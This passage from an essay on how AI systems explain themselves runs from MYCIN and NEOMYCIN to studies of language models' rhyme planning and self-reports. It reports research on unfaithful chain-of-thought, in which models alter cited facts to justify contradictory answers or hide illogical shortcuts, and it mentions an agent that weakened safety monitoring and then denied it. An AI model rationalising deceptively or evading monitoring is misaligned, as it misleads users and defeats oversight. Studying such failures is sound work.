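The writer left behind a tree, which Swartout calls the refinement structure, that ran from "administer digitalis" down to the built-in operations. For any step in the finished program, the tree shows the goal the step serves, and the principle and causal facts that produced it. The tree is the earliest design record in this history, and Explainable Expert Systems later made such a record one of its four stores.

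When the new program asks for the patient's calcium level and the physician types "why?", XPLAIN finds the step in the tree and translates what lies above it. It replies that it is anticipating digitalis toxicity and that high calcium also increases automaticity, so it will reduce the dose if calcium is high. The reply includes "also" because the physician has just asked about potassium and received the full chain up to fibrillation. The old Digitalis Therapy Advisor answered the calcium question by listing its goals, which were to begin therapy, check sensitivities, and check sensitivity due to calcium. XPLAIN's principles also had labels that separated medical steps from record keeping, so its explanations could leave out the kind of record keeping that cluttered the Advisor's account of myxedema.

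The finished program could not have given this answer without the tree, because its instruction to reduce the dose when calcium is high doesn't mention automaticity. Even a clever reader couldn't recover the reason from the code, because different reasons can lead to the same instruction. The old Advisor treated thyroid problems and advanced age as sensitivities, like high calcium. Swartout later came to think this was wrong. Thyroid problems and age tend to impair the kidneys, so the body clears the drug more slowly, whereas calcium changes how the heart responds to it. The checks look alike in the code, but a doctor who could measure the drug in the patient's blood would want to know the difference, because the measurement would reflect slow clearance but not a more sensitive heart.

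XPLAIN also keeps the program consistent with its principle. To add another sensitivity, a builder adds the causal link to the domain model, and XPLAIN's program writer derives the new check. The program can then give the principle as its reason without ignoring a case that the principle covers according to the domain model.

XPLAIN can describe its principle in English and list the findings it applies to, but it cannot justify the principle or the causal facts. Its answer about calcium justifies lowering the dose, but not the size of the reduction.

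Recorded reasons also help with repairs. *Representation and Use of Explicit Justifications for Knowledge Base Refinement* (1985) describes a system that, when a rule fails, uses its recorded justifications to find which supporting beliefs might be wrong. If XPLAIN's calcium check kept reducing doses needlessly, the fault could lie in the link from calcium to automaticity or the principle about drugs, among other places. Someone repairing the old Advisor would have known only that the check was not working properly.

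### Clancey's second thoughts

By 1993 Clancey no longer saw a justification as objective. He called it a design rationale, one of several that could be given for and against the same rule. He thought that writing one could mean reconsidering what the program is for.

Suppose a hospital finds that the tetracycline rule is denying the drug to children whose infections resist everything else. The staff now have a reason to rewrite the rule, even though the chemistry of teeth has not changed. One doctor may want an exception, while another defends the old rule because most of these children could eventually take another drug. The doctors can disagree about the rule even if they agree on every causal fact.

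This revision is convincing about the choice of a rule but less so about the facts behind it, since whether tetracycline stains teeth does not depend on how anybody uses MYCIN. A justification usually combines claims that evidence can refute with judgements about what matters. Clancey's word "rationale" suits the judgements better than the claims.

It also changed his idea of teaching. If he could start again, he would give medical students MYCIN itself and challenge them to make it fail on new cases from the clinic and explain why. He wanted students to ask where a classification of diseases came from, who disagreed with it and what it glossed over. A justification written into the program would have answered few of these questions.

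### A proof with every step and no story

Mathematical proof is a purer sort of justification because it doesn't depend on judgements like those about teeth. Chandrasekaran cites it as an explanation that can persuade people without showing how anyone discovered the result. The gap between proof and discovery was unusually wide in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model, and published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments.

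Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small part of Lean, called the kernel, uses basic logical axioms to check that an argument has no gaps. Several independent checkers accepted the proof, and the organisations behind Lean certified it the next day. But even a perfect justification depends on what its terms mean, and the kernel can't check whether the statement at the top of a file is the famous problem, so people had to check that themselves. According to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*, they did this first, using a definition that experts had already reviewed.

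The Lean proof follows the chain of reasons all the way down, which no explanation of the tetracycline rule could do, but it tells a reader very little about why the primes behave this way. Clancey's account of satisfying explanations would lead us to expect this, because the proof stops at logical axioms rather than at ideas that number theorists recognise. Maksym Radziwiłł, a mathematician at New York University, told Quanta that mathematics is about the question "why?" and that the proof "doesn't answer it at all", as quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

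The code also doesn't record which ideas came first, what failed or who suggested what. Alpöge gave some of that history in a separate letter, which the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge had combined two ideas in a simplified setting and found a comparable situation for the real problem, and Claude did much of the work from there. Among other things, Claude worked out how long a certain chain of mathematical transformations had to be. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports a footnote in which Alpöge admits that he is not yet expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his description of them comes from a machine-written summary. A reader could therefore doubt the story of the discovery without having reason to doubt the theorem.

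Someone who understands a proof can do something new with it. In August 2026, an earlier attempt by Claude on the Riemann hypothesis failed but made progress on a related problem. The mathematician Youness Lamzouri confirmed that progress by a more intuitive route and then went beyond it, as Live Science's *AI's failed attempt to crack the Riemann hypothesis* reports. He showed his understanding in much the same way as someone who knows why tetracycline is bad for a six-year-old and can work out that it is risky in pregnancy.

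Explanations of the full proof began to appear within days. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes a version that an Anthropic team and Claude had cut to 76,000 lines by 25 November. It also describes an account by Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, which sets out the core argument in 15 steps. A central idea is to construct mathematical objects that must be highly divisible but can't be very large. The conflict between these requirements leads to the estimates the proof needs. A mathematician can remember this idea and try it on another problem. Others used AI to write much longer reconstructions, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages. A team in Zagreb also turned the code into an article. The team's leader, Siniša Slijepčević, says in srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a* that the more understandable logical structure mattered even more than the translation.

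These accounts do not make the theorem more certain. They can also be wrong where the proof is right, since Lean verifies only the code, not what people or models write about it. According to Root.cz, nobody has yet completed an independent human review of the long reconstructions. For now, readers can rely on the proof without understanding it, but the explanations they can understand still need checking.

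### Arguments for either answer

Unlike MYCIN, a language model can explain that young children should not take tetracycline because of its effect on their teeth, since many texts describe that effect. But its recommendation may not depend on that reason. *Deep Learning and Knowledge* (2024), a philosophy paper, contrasts Gilbert Ryle's idea of "knowledge how" with knowledge that comes with a rationale. It argues that neural networks produce knowledge how but, because they are opaque, generally not the rationale. Opacity can't be the only explanation, since anyone could read MYCIN's rules and they had no rationale either. The difficulty with a language model is more that it can supply a rationale for almost anything, and nobody can tell from its weights which one, if any, affected the answer.

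*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), by Arcuschin and colleagues, tests this with pairs of questions of the form "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" The researchers used 4,834 pairs and filtered them so that answering "yes" to both, or "no" to both, would be a contradiction. They compared several chains of thought for each question.

Some models contradicted themselves and gave an argument for each answer. For example, a model asked whether one river is longer than another might answer yes and give two lengths that support this. Asked the question the other way round, it might answer yes again, with a different length for one of the rivers. Arcuschin and colleagues found that models systematically changed the facts they cited in this way. In other cases the models switched to a different way of reasoning, as if the model in the example had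 compared the countries the rivers cross instead of their lengths. The researchers call this implicit post-hoc rationalization.

Each argument could look fine on its own, and one may be sound, since one of the answers must be right. But a model that adjusts its facts to suit a "yes" did not derive the "yes" from those facts. XPLAIN stores the link from calcium to automaticity once and uses it in every explanation that needs it. A language model generates the fact afresh each time, so the fact can change when the model has to support a different answer.

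A contradiction could also come from chance, because a model may recall a number differently from one run to the next, so it matters that the researchers found patterns across several chains per question. Their questions contained no planted hints, unlike those in the previous section's experiments, so the results are closer to ordinary use, although the questions did not come from real users. The comparisons are still a narrow test, because each has one correct answer and needs no principle more complicated than "the larger number wins". A recommendation about a drug gives a model far more room to choose which considerations to mention.

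The same paper describes a second failure, in which a model solving hard mathematics problems sometimes reached the correct answer by a clearly illogical step and did not acknowledge the shortcut. When the researchers asked about that step in a separate run, the model classified it as illogical, so it could recognize the flaw in the argument it had given.

Checking whether a model gives the same answer without its chain of thought may not be enough to catch such justifications. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that answers mostly stayed the same on questions where the model had a strong belief before it reasoned, while unfaithful reasoning was more likely where its belief was weak. A model with a strong prior belief may not need the argument to reach its answer, but can still give a good one, as a doctor can for a familiar rule. Arguments for close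 calls deserve the most suspicion, and close calls are also where users are most likely to want a reason.

### Trying the principle on another case

The paired questions suggest a more general test, which is to check whether the principle a model gives for one answer predicts its other answers. *PotARCin* did this with grid puzzles, using rules that a computer could apply, and the models often broke the rules they had stated. Medical and legal principles are harder to test, because someone has to decide what they imply.

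XPLAIN's principle can illustrate such a test. Suppose a model recommends less digitalis for a patient with high calcium, explaining that the drug and high calcium both increase automaticity. A tester then describes two more patients in separate conversations, so that the model can't repeat its earlier answer. One takes digitalis and has low potassium, and by the principle this patient also needs a smaller dose. The other has high calcium but takes a drug with no effect on automaticity, so the principle gives no reason to reduce the dose. If the model reduces it anyway, it may just be associating high calcium with caution.

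A correct answer about potassium is weak evidence that the model applied the principle, because textbooks list low potassium as a reason to reduce digitalis and the model could have learned that fact separately. A tester can avoid this problem by inventing a drug and a condition, stating in the prompt that both cause the same dangerous change, and asking for a dose for a patient with the condition without mentioning the principle. XPLAIN would pass this test once someone entered the two causal links.

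A model that fails may reply that the new case is an exception, and sometimes it will be right. Principles in medicine have many exceptions, as the child with the untreatable infection shows. But an exception needs a reason too, and the tester can try that reason on other patients. If the reason applies only to the patient who exposed the inconsistency, the model probably made it up to defend its answer.

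## Describing control strategy

A program can apply a sound rule correctly and still leave the user wondering why it used that rule at that point. In Mary's consultation, for example, MYCIN settled on meningitis before considering whether it was bacterial. Many physicians would also establish the general disease before the particular kind. MYCIN did so because it tests a rule's clauses in order, and the rule's author had put the clause about meningitis first. Hasling and colleagues call the approach behind this ordering top-down refinement, but nothing in MYCIN's knowledge base described it.

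### Order with a reason and order without one

In one consultation that Clancey prints, MYCIN asks nine questions in a row about possible clues to a cause of meningitis. The first is whether the patient has ever had any type of surgery, and the second is whether the patient has had neurosurgery. They come in that order because a "no" to the first would make the second pointless.

MYCIN then asks whether the patient lives in a crowded environment, and after that whether the patient has a recent history of alcoholism. This order has no medical reason. MYCIN tries its rules in numerical order, which is the order in which the team entered them, and crowding comes up in rule 533 and alcoholism in rule 535. It would have tried both rules whichever came first.

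An honest answer to "Why did you ask about crowding before alcohol?" would therefore be that 533 is a lower number than 535. This is a true strategic explanation, but it is useful to a physician only as a warning not to read anything into the order. A student who assumed the order was deliberate might learn to suspect crowding before alcoholism, which MYCIN's developers did not mean to teach.

The questions look alike on the screen, so a user can't tell which parts of the order are deliberate. Clancey found MYCIN's overall strategy by drawing a tree of its goals and listing them in the order the program settled them. MYCIN first decides whether there is an infection, then which one, and then whether the laboratory cultures are contaminated and which organisms have grown in them. It then considers organisms that the cultures don't show, again moving from meningitis to bacterial meningitis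 to particular bacteria. Clancey's team also spent many hours with the original authors working out what individual clauses were for.

Randall Davis, who had developed MYCIN's explanation facility, had already devised metarules, which are rules about other rules, to control the order in which MYCIN tries its rules. One metarule applies to patients with a pelvic abscess, and makes MYCIN try rules that mention a family of bacteria called Enterobacteriaceae before rules that mention gram-positive rods. The principle behind it is that common causes should come first, but the metarule doesn't state this. An infection with different common causes would need another metarule, which would also leave the principle out. A program with such metarules could give a student many examples of its strategy without being able to describe it.

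### NEOMYCIN's tasks and metarules

Clancey and his colleagues rebuilt MYCIN's knowledge as a new system, NEOMYCIN, which kept the diagnostic procedure separate from the medical knowledge. The medical knowledge included labels for how its parts were related, such as "subtype" or "unusual cause", and the procedure referred only to these labels. For example, one of the procedure's metarules is to pursue any unusual causes of a hypothesis. When the hypothesis is bacterial meningitis, NEOMYCIN looks up the "unusual cause" label, finds gram-negative rods and two other groups of bacteria, and adds them to its list of hypotheses. This metarule comes after the one for common causes, and the builders marked that order as deliberate.

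The procedure consists of tasks and metarules. A task is a goal, such as testing a hypothesis, and its metarules are the ways to achieve it. Each metarule has a condition and an action.

1. NEOMYCIN begins a task and compares the conditions of its metarules with the medical knowledge and with what has happened so far in the consultation.
2. When a condition holds, NEOMYCIN carries out the action, which may be to ask the physician a question, apply a medical rule or begin another task.
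3. For some tasks the metarules are successive steps, and NEOMYCIN goes through them once. For others they are alternatives in order of preference, and it continues until it has achieved the task.
4. Whenever it begins a task or a metarule succeeds, NEOMYCIN adds an entry to its audit trail. The entry for a task includes its focus, such as the hypothesis under test, and the metarule that called it. The entry for a metarule includes any questions it led to and the answers.

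In 1983 there were 30 tasks and 74 metarules, none of which mentioned medicine. Hasling and colleagues suggest that the same strategy might work in other fields. Clancey had called such knowledge "domain-independent" but later regretted the word, and in his 1993 retrospective he prefers "domain-general". The metarule about unusual causes mentions no disease, but it works only if someone has sorted the causes in a field into common and unusual ones.

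### Why ask how bad the headache is?

Hasling and colleagues print a consultation about Mary, a 42-year-old with a headache, a stiff neck and nausea. NEOMYCIN asks how many days the headache has lasted, and the physician answers ten. It then asks how severe the headache is on a scale from 0 to 4, and the physician types WHY.

NEOMYCIN replies that it is trying to characterize the data it has just obtained and to develop the differential, the list of diseases that might explain the patient's condition. It adds that severity is a characterizing feature of headache. The physician can also type ABSTRACT, which produces the same first sentence followed by a more general reason, that a piece of data the program can request is a characterizing feature of the recent finding under consideration.

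Both answers come from one metarule: if the program can request a characterizing feature of the finding it is considering, it should find out about that feature. NEOMYCIN produces the abstract answer by translating the metarule's condition, and the concrete answer by consulting the audit trail and filling in "headache" and "severity". If Mary had come in with a cough, the abstract answer would have been the same, but the concrete one would have named some feature of coughs. The physician can therefore learn from the abstract answer what to expect with other patients, and can check whether it holds for them.

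Typing WHY again moves up a level in the procedure. NEOMYCIN explains that the headache is a new finding, which it must characterize before using it in the diagnosis. If the physician types WHY once more, NEOMYCIN answers that it is gathering identifying information, starting with the patient's main complaint. These answers tell the physician what stage the consultation has reached, whereas typing WHY in MYCIN usually led from one medical goal to another.

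The same task can also lead to different answers. NEOMYCIN asks whether Mary has a fever because it is testing for infection, with which fever is strongly associated. Ten questions later it asks about granulomas (small clumps of inflamed tissue) in an earlier biopsy because it is testing for tuberculosis, which granulomas would make "more likely". The two questions come from different metarules within the same task, and the wording shows that granulomas would be weaker evidence for tuberculosis than fever would be for infection.

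There is little evidence that people benefited from these answers. Hasling and colleagues mention trials but give no figures, and report only that users need to understand the medical concepts before they can appreciate the strategy. NEOMYCIN also could not yet explain why a metarule had failed, why its metarules were in a particular order or what justified them. So the gap that Clancey had found in MYCIN's clauses partly recurred in NEOMYCIN's metarules, whose order had a reason that the program couldn't give.

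### Control outside the metarules

NEOMYCIN's builders found that it could explain its strategy only where tasks and metarules controlled everything. At first, other parts of the program also had some control. A metarule might apply a medical rule that needed a fact only another medical rule could supply, and this chain might end in a question to the physician. No task corresponded to the steps in between. Ordinary functions in the program's code made other decisions, such as whether to ask the physician for a fact or try to infer it first. The resulting questions did not fit into the task structure, and NEOMYCIN could not explain them adequately.

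Hasling and colleagues therefore rewrote two of MYCIN's old functions, one for acquiring data and one for applying rules, as tasks and metarules. The explanations became more accurate, but some were of little interest. Most physicians don't need to know that the program always asks for a certain fact before trying its rules. Hasling and colleagues conclude that the explanation should skip such steps and go on to the higher task. The system still has to represent these steps to identify which ones to leave out.

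Clancey later identified another drawback, which is that a fuller account of a strategy can make the strategy more fragile. One of NEOMYCIN's principles is to ask a general question before a specific one, such as asking whether Mary is taking any medication before asking whether she is taking penicillin. This makes sense if the physician is in a hurry and the specific finding is rare. If a builder replaced the principle with those conditions, the program could explain why it was asking a general question at that point. But it would need information about how rare every finding is and whether the physician is in a hurry, and it would stop asking general questions in some situations where they would have helped.

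### Generic tasks and "Why didn't you consider this?"

The group at Ohio State began with types of problem. Chandrasekaran defines a "generic task" by what a kind of problem solving takes in and produces, the form of knowledge it needs, and the control strategy that suits it. The group had identified six such tasks. In one, hierarchical classification, the program tests a category. If the category fits, the program moves on to its subcategories; otherwise it rejects the category and everything below it. In another, routine design, the program chooses a plan for a component, hands parts of the plan down to more specialized components, and passes failures back up.

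For each task, the group wanted a programming language with the strategy built in. A system written in such a language "establishes" and "rejects" categories, or "selects" plans, so a trace of its run already describes its strategy. Chandrasekaran contrasts this with R1, an expert system that does a limited kind of design by working through a fixed sequence of subtasks. Its builders wrote it in a general-purpose rule language, so the code shows rules that fire when their conditions hold, and the sequence of subtasks is much harder to see.

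When the user in the earlier example asks why the program didn't consider portal hypertension, such a system can give a three-part answer, and each part could be wrong independently.

| Part of the answer | What it draws on | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| The program had ruled out circulatory diseases | The execution trace | It had not ruled them out in this run |
| Portal hypertension is a special case of circulatory disease | The system's classification of diseases | The system files it elsewhere |
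| The program skips special cases once it has ruled out the general one | The control strategy | It goes on to consider special cases of other categories it has rejected |

A bare trace would not mention portal hypertension, so the user could not tell whether the program had a reason for skipping it or lacked the concept. The strategic part of the explanation also shows where the program could have gone wrong. If it rejected circulatory diseases by mistake, it never looked at any of them, and a physician who knows this can reconsider the whole category.

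A strategy can also contain a judgement that the user doesn't share. In another of Chandrasekaran's invented dialogues, a user asks an economic program why it isn't suggesting higher tariffs to reduce the trade deficit. The program answers that tariffs have political costs and that it considers politically easier plans first. An economist might accept all the program's claims about tariffs and still want the most effective plan first.

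Chandrasekaran and his colleagues tested their ideas on the Mission Planning Assistant, a prototype that planned air force missions with about 200 small components. One component rated the A-10 aircraft for a mission. It ruled the aircraft out, explaining that the weather was good but the target had surface-to-air missiles. The explanation began with a phrase from the component that had requested the rating, which said that the program was selecting an aircraft to consider. The user could then ask for that component's explanation too. Chandrasekaran and his colleagues admit that the prototype was incomplete as a planner. The approach also works only on types of problems that somebody has already analyzed.

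### Two things that could count as strategy in a network

A language model has no metarules to read, so a researcher who wants to know its strategy must first decide what to look for. The strategy could be a plan, meaning an internal state that forms early in a run and determines what comes later, or a stable disposition, meaning a tendency to order or weigh things the same way across runs. NEOMYCIN had both, since its metarules fixed its dispositions and its audit trail recorded what it was pursuing at each point.

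Behaviour alone is weak evidence of which strategy someone is following. Clancey observed that the same series of questions from a student can fit several strategies, depending on what we assume the student knows about medicine. A student who asks about travel early on may be following a rule to take a general history first, or may already suspect a tropical disease. To find out which, a teacher would have to change something, perhaps by mentioning that the patient has never been abroad, and see what the student asks next. Experiments on language models work in a similar way.

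### Choosing the rhyme first

The Anthropic researchers who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 also studied how it writes rhyming couplets. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Because the model produces one token at a time, the researchers had expected it to look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

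The researchers found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. These features influenced the line's earlier words as well as its last one. For example, the "rabbit" features helped to produce the word "like", which sets up the comparison. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it.

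The researchers also inserted plans. In a random sample of 25 poems, they activated the features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and in 70% of cases the model ended its line with the inserted word. One poem began with the moon casting its gentle light, and the model's second line ended in "night" without intervention. With "green" inserted, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." The new line makes sense but doesn't rhyme, so the model evidently followed the inserted plan even though the purpose of planning was to rhyme. In the carrot poem, changing the same features at other points in the text had no effect on the last word.

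This is good evidence of a plan, because altering the state early on changed what came later in the way we would expect if the model were following one. It is weaker evidence of a general strategy, because the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method may have missed such features in the other poems, or the model may sometimes improvise. If Claude 3.5 Haiku told a user that it always chooses the rhyme first, the claim would go beyond this evidence.

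Other models may not plan in the same way. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested models of more than ten sizes from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families on couplets. A linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity, could read the coming rhyme at the end of the first line in all three families, and more easily in larger models. The paper then used activation patching, which replaces part of a model's internal activity with activity from another run, to test whether the models used that information. Only Gemma-3-27B did. In that model, control over the rhyme passed from the rhyming word in the first line to the line boundary at around layer 30.

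So a network can contain information about the future that doesn't guide its behavior. A researcher who had used only the probe might have concluded that all of these models had plans.

*What's the plan?* (2026) reports more favourable results, with planning circuits that parallel those in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Steering, which means pushing the network's internal activity in a chosen direction, could change the rhyme or the answer to a question across many models. The results don't necessarily conflict, because steering shows that a model will respond to a push at a certain point, while patching is closer to testing whether the activity that normally occurs there causes the output.

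The same paper points out that the hint experiments are also evidence of planning. If a model writes an argument to fit a suggested answer, it must already have been considering that answer when it began. The strategic explanation would be that the model started from the conclusion and chose steps to fit it.

### Reporting a learned tendency

A disposition is easier to test if researchers trained it into the model. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) builds on *Tell me about yourself* (Jan Betley and colleagues, 2025), which trained models on examples of behaviour that showed a broad tendency, such as seeking or avoiding risk. The models could then describe the tendency with significant accuracy, although the examples did not describe it and the prompt contained no clue to it.

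"I take risks" is a rather vague report, and Plunkett and colleagues wanted numbers. They invented 100 characters, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for instance, was always choosing between two condos, which differed in five attributes such as floor area and ceiling height. The researchers gave each attribute a random weight ωᵢ between −100 and +100. A character chose whichever option o had the higher score, where oᵢ is the option's normalized value on attribute i:

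score(o) = ω₁o₁ + ω₂o₂ + ω₃o₃ + ω₄o₄ + ω₅o₅

Suppose Macbeth weights natural light at +80 and ceiling height at −40, and two condos are equal on every other attribute. A condo with values of 0.9 for light and 0.5 for ceiling height scores 72 − 20 = 52, and one with 0.6 and 0.1 scores 48 − 4 = 44, so Macbeth chooses the first. Someone who sees enough of these choices could work out that he likes light and dislikes high ceilings.

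The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, 5,000 in all, without showing them the weights. They had each model make 50 new choices per character and used those choices to estimate the weights it was actually using. In separate conversations, they asked the model how heavily it was weighting each attribute. The model could not look back at its own choices, and it could not guess the weights from common sense because they were random.

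| Correlation with the weights the trained model used | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Weights reported by the original model, before any of this training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Weights reported after training on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Weights reported after further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

A correlation of 0.54 is well above chance, but the reported weights account for only about 29% of the variation in the weights GPT-4o used (0.54² ≈ 0.29). After the further training, this rises to about 55%. A user who asked about one attribute could still get a badly wrong answer. The true figures may be somewhat higher, since the researchers estimated each set of weights from 50 choices. For comparison, the highest correlation Plunkett and colleagues know of in similar studies of people is about 0.80.

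The further training used examples of correct reports for half of the characters, and the researchers tested the models on the other half. It also improved reports of preferences that nobody had trained into the models. For 100 new characters, where the models relied on their own ideas of what, say, Jean Valjean would want in a cereal, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This makes it less likely that the models had only learned to repeat the weights from the first experiment.

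Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models find their weights by introspection. Training on Macbeth's choices might also have made the model inclined to describe Macbeth as someone who likes light, without connecting that description to the process of choosing. Either way, an accurate report is useful to a user who wants to predict the system's choices. The next section covers tests of whether models have access to their internal states.

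A set of weights is also only part of a strategy. It determines which option the model chooses, whereas NEOMYCIN's metarules determined what to ask and when. A closer parallel would be to train a model to investigate problems in some arbitrary order, such as always starting with the explanation that is easiest to check, and then ask it what order it follows. The researchers could compare its answer with what it does on new problems, as they did with the condos.

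### Stated plans and what agents do

AI agents, language models that act through software tools over many steps, often state a plan before they begin. The plan is a strategic explanation, and anyone with a log of the agent's actions can check whether the agent followed it.

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for three models on four sets of tasks. Each model first chose a type of plan and wrote it out. With the plan in its prompt, it then worked as agents usually do, taking one action at a time and using each result to choose the next. A program matched the actions to the plan's steps and counted the plan as followed only if every step it could check occurred in the stated order, though the agent could do other things in between.

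| Percentage of runs that kept the declared plan | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks in a simulated home (ALFWorld) | 27.4 | 23.7 | 21.5 |
| Tasks on websites (Mind2Web) | 44.6 | 36.1 | 28.2 |
| Tasks on websites (WebArena) | 67.9 | 42.2 | 61.4 |
| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 25.4 | 23.5 | 12.1 |

Agents were least likely to follow their long plans. On Mind2Web, DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed 73% of its shortest plans but only 6% of those with more than ten steps. Some of this decline comes from the scoring, since one missed step fails the whole plan. An agent with an 80% chance of carrying out each step would complete a five-step plan only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33) and a ten-step plan about a tenth of the time. So agents could have done most of what they planned despite the low percentages. Also, none of the three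 models was among the strongest of 2026.

An agent can also have a good reason to depart from its plan. If it plans to look for a mug in the cupboard and then sees one on the table, it should pick that one up. But the plan still gave the user a false forecast, and if the agent later presents the plan as an account of how it did the task, that account is false too. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring and then falsely denied doing so.

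*From Plan to Action* (Hirzel and Jabbarvand, 2026) examined 21,120 runs of a programming agent using four models and found that stated plans do influence agents. The researchers supplied the plans and tried eight variations. A standard plan helped the agents fix more software problems, and periodic reminders of the plan could reduce violations. A poor plan made the results worse than no plan, which would be hard to explain if the agents had ignored it. Without a plan, the agents fell back on routines they had learned in training, which were often incomplete or inconsistently applied. An agent's behaviour may thus depend on both the plan in its prompt and a habit that the plan doesn't mention.

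Oota and colleagues also tried having ordinary code control the order instead of the model. The model chose one of four types of plan, and the code enforced it. With a hierarchical plan, for instance, the code had one part of the system divide the task into subgoals and pass them to other parts. The success rate rose from 48% to 92% on the household tasks and from 36% to 44% on software repair. Keeping to a plan may not account for the whole improvement, since the type of plan that did best on the household tasks carries out several candidate plans and keeps the most promising result.

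This design resembles Chandrasekaran's, because a person has written the strategies in advance and the system's records show which one it used. If a user asks why the agent divided a task into subgoals, the system can truthfully answer from its records that the model selected a hierarchical plan, which the code carries out by dividing the task. The records don't explain why the model selected that type of plan. For every model and set of tasks tested, the model's choices led to less success than using the best single type throughout. Hasling and colleagues dealt with hidden control by rewriting the functions that contained it as metarules, but nobody can yet do that with the part of a language model that chooses a plan.

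## Whether a system can report on itself

According to Chandrasekaran, a program can find the content of an explanation in two ways. It can introspect, which means examining its record of the run and the parts of its knowledge base that it used. Or it can concoct an explanation that makes the answer plausible but does not depend on how the program reached it. Chandrasekaran didn't mean "concoct" as an accusation. A program that kept no record has to concoct its explanation, and concocting may be better if the record would mean nothing to the user. For example, a physician might well have preferred a concocted explanation to the old Digitalis Therapy Advisor's bookkeeping about myxedema.

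A justification can be good even if the program made it up. Someone who has never seen the Advisor could correctly explain from a pharmacology textbook why high calcium calls for less digitalis.

A trace explanation is more constrained because it makes claims about one run. A guess at the steps might be right, but nobody could tell without checking the record or examining the computation in some other way.

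Definitions and strategies fall in between. An outsider could work out which kidneys the Advisor counts as "stable" by feeding it enough cases, or infer a program's usual order of questions from many consultations. Neither requires the record of any particular run. But the reason a program departed from its usual order in one consultation depends on what happened in that consultation.

### Wick and Thompson's case for reconstruction

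Expert systems traditionally explained themselves by trimming and rewording their execution traces. In 1992 Wick and Thompson proposed generating explanations with a separate problem-solving process instead. *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving* (Wick, 1994) summarises the idea. The line of reasoning is the path the expert system took from the data to its conclusion, and the line of explanation is the path the user follows through the explanation. The separate process takes some elements of the reasoning and looks for plausible connections between them, using other knowledge where it helps.

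One argument for letting an explanation differ from the program's actual reasoning is that the best method for a computer may make a poor explanation for a reader. Suppose a program sets a dose by comparing the patient with ten thousand earlier patients on sixty measurements. An accurate trace would be long and not very informative, whereas a physician could check a short argument about calcium and the heart. Separating the explanation from the reasoning also lets the builders choose a reasoning method without worrying whether users can follow it.

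Wick also appeals to human experts, who can't remember many of the details of how they solved a problem. When asked, they combine what they remember with related knowledge, such as what the textbooks say. He suggests that this freedom to add to what they remember may be partly why human explanations are so good. But it can also make them false. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites experiments that Nisbett and Wilson described in 1977, in which people confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes.

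I find it hardest to dismiss the argument that reconstruction can improve the answer. People often notice a mistake while explaining a problem to a colleague. A program that tries to justify a rule it learned from experience might also find exceptions that the learning process missed. This only works if the attempt to justify the rule can fail, as with the causal stories doctors use to check a diagnosis.

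Researchers argued heatedly at workshops in 1988 and 1990 about whether explanation was a task of its own. Wick reports that by 1993 most participants at a similar workshop accepted that it was, though serious questions about reconstruction remained open.

### Prepared text and honest reconstructions

The simplest way to make a program explain itself is to write the explanations in advance, which Swartout calls canned text. For example, a program for treating adults might print a message that the patient is too young. Swartout's main objection is that programmers can change the code and the text independently. Suppose a program reduces a dose when the patient's calcium is above 10. If a programmer raises that threshold to 11 but forgets to update the message, a physician whose patient is at 10.5 will read that the program reduces the dose at that level, when it no longer does.

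He also objects that the programmer has to anticipate every question, which is nearly impossible for a large system. His other objection is that the program has no model of what the text means, so it can't offer an analogy or give the same explanation in less detail. Text that a program generates from its own code at least changes when the code does.

A reconstruction, like canned text, can stop matching what the program does. If someone changes the expert system's rules but not the knowledge behind its explanations, the program may produce a fluent argument for a conclusion it now reaches on other grounds. A reconstruction that borrows from a textbook also lacks the fidelity that Moore and Paris ask for.

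An explanation constructed after the decision can still be honest if the user knows that it was. "I reduced the dose because calcium raises the heart's automaticity" sounds like a report of the program's reasoning. An honest version might be: "The program chose this dose by comparing the patient with earlier patients. An argument found afterwards, which the program did not use, also supports a lower dose." It would also help the user to know how often the explainer fails to find an argument.

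The builders of an expert system could supply all of this. A language model would have to identify which considerations affected its answer, or report that it can't.

### What would count as access

Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1 when it added 36 and 59 was a reconstructed explanation, and an observer who had only read the sum could have written it. That example doesn't show that every self-report is like this. Philosophers use the term privileged access for a way of knowing one's own mental states that other people lack. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you can notice without watching your own behaviour. The case for something similar in language models has four premises:

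1. When a model answers a question about its earlier processing, the network can draw on internal activity from earlier in the text as well as on the words.
2. That activity contains information the words do not, such as a planned rhyme.
3. Training could have given the model a way to use this information when it describes itself.
4. Its self-reports do in fact use it.

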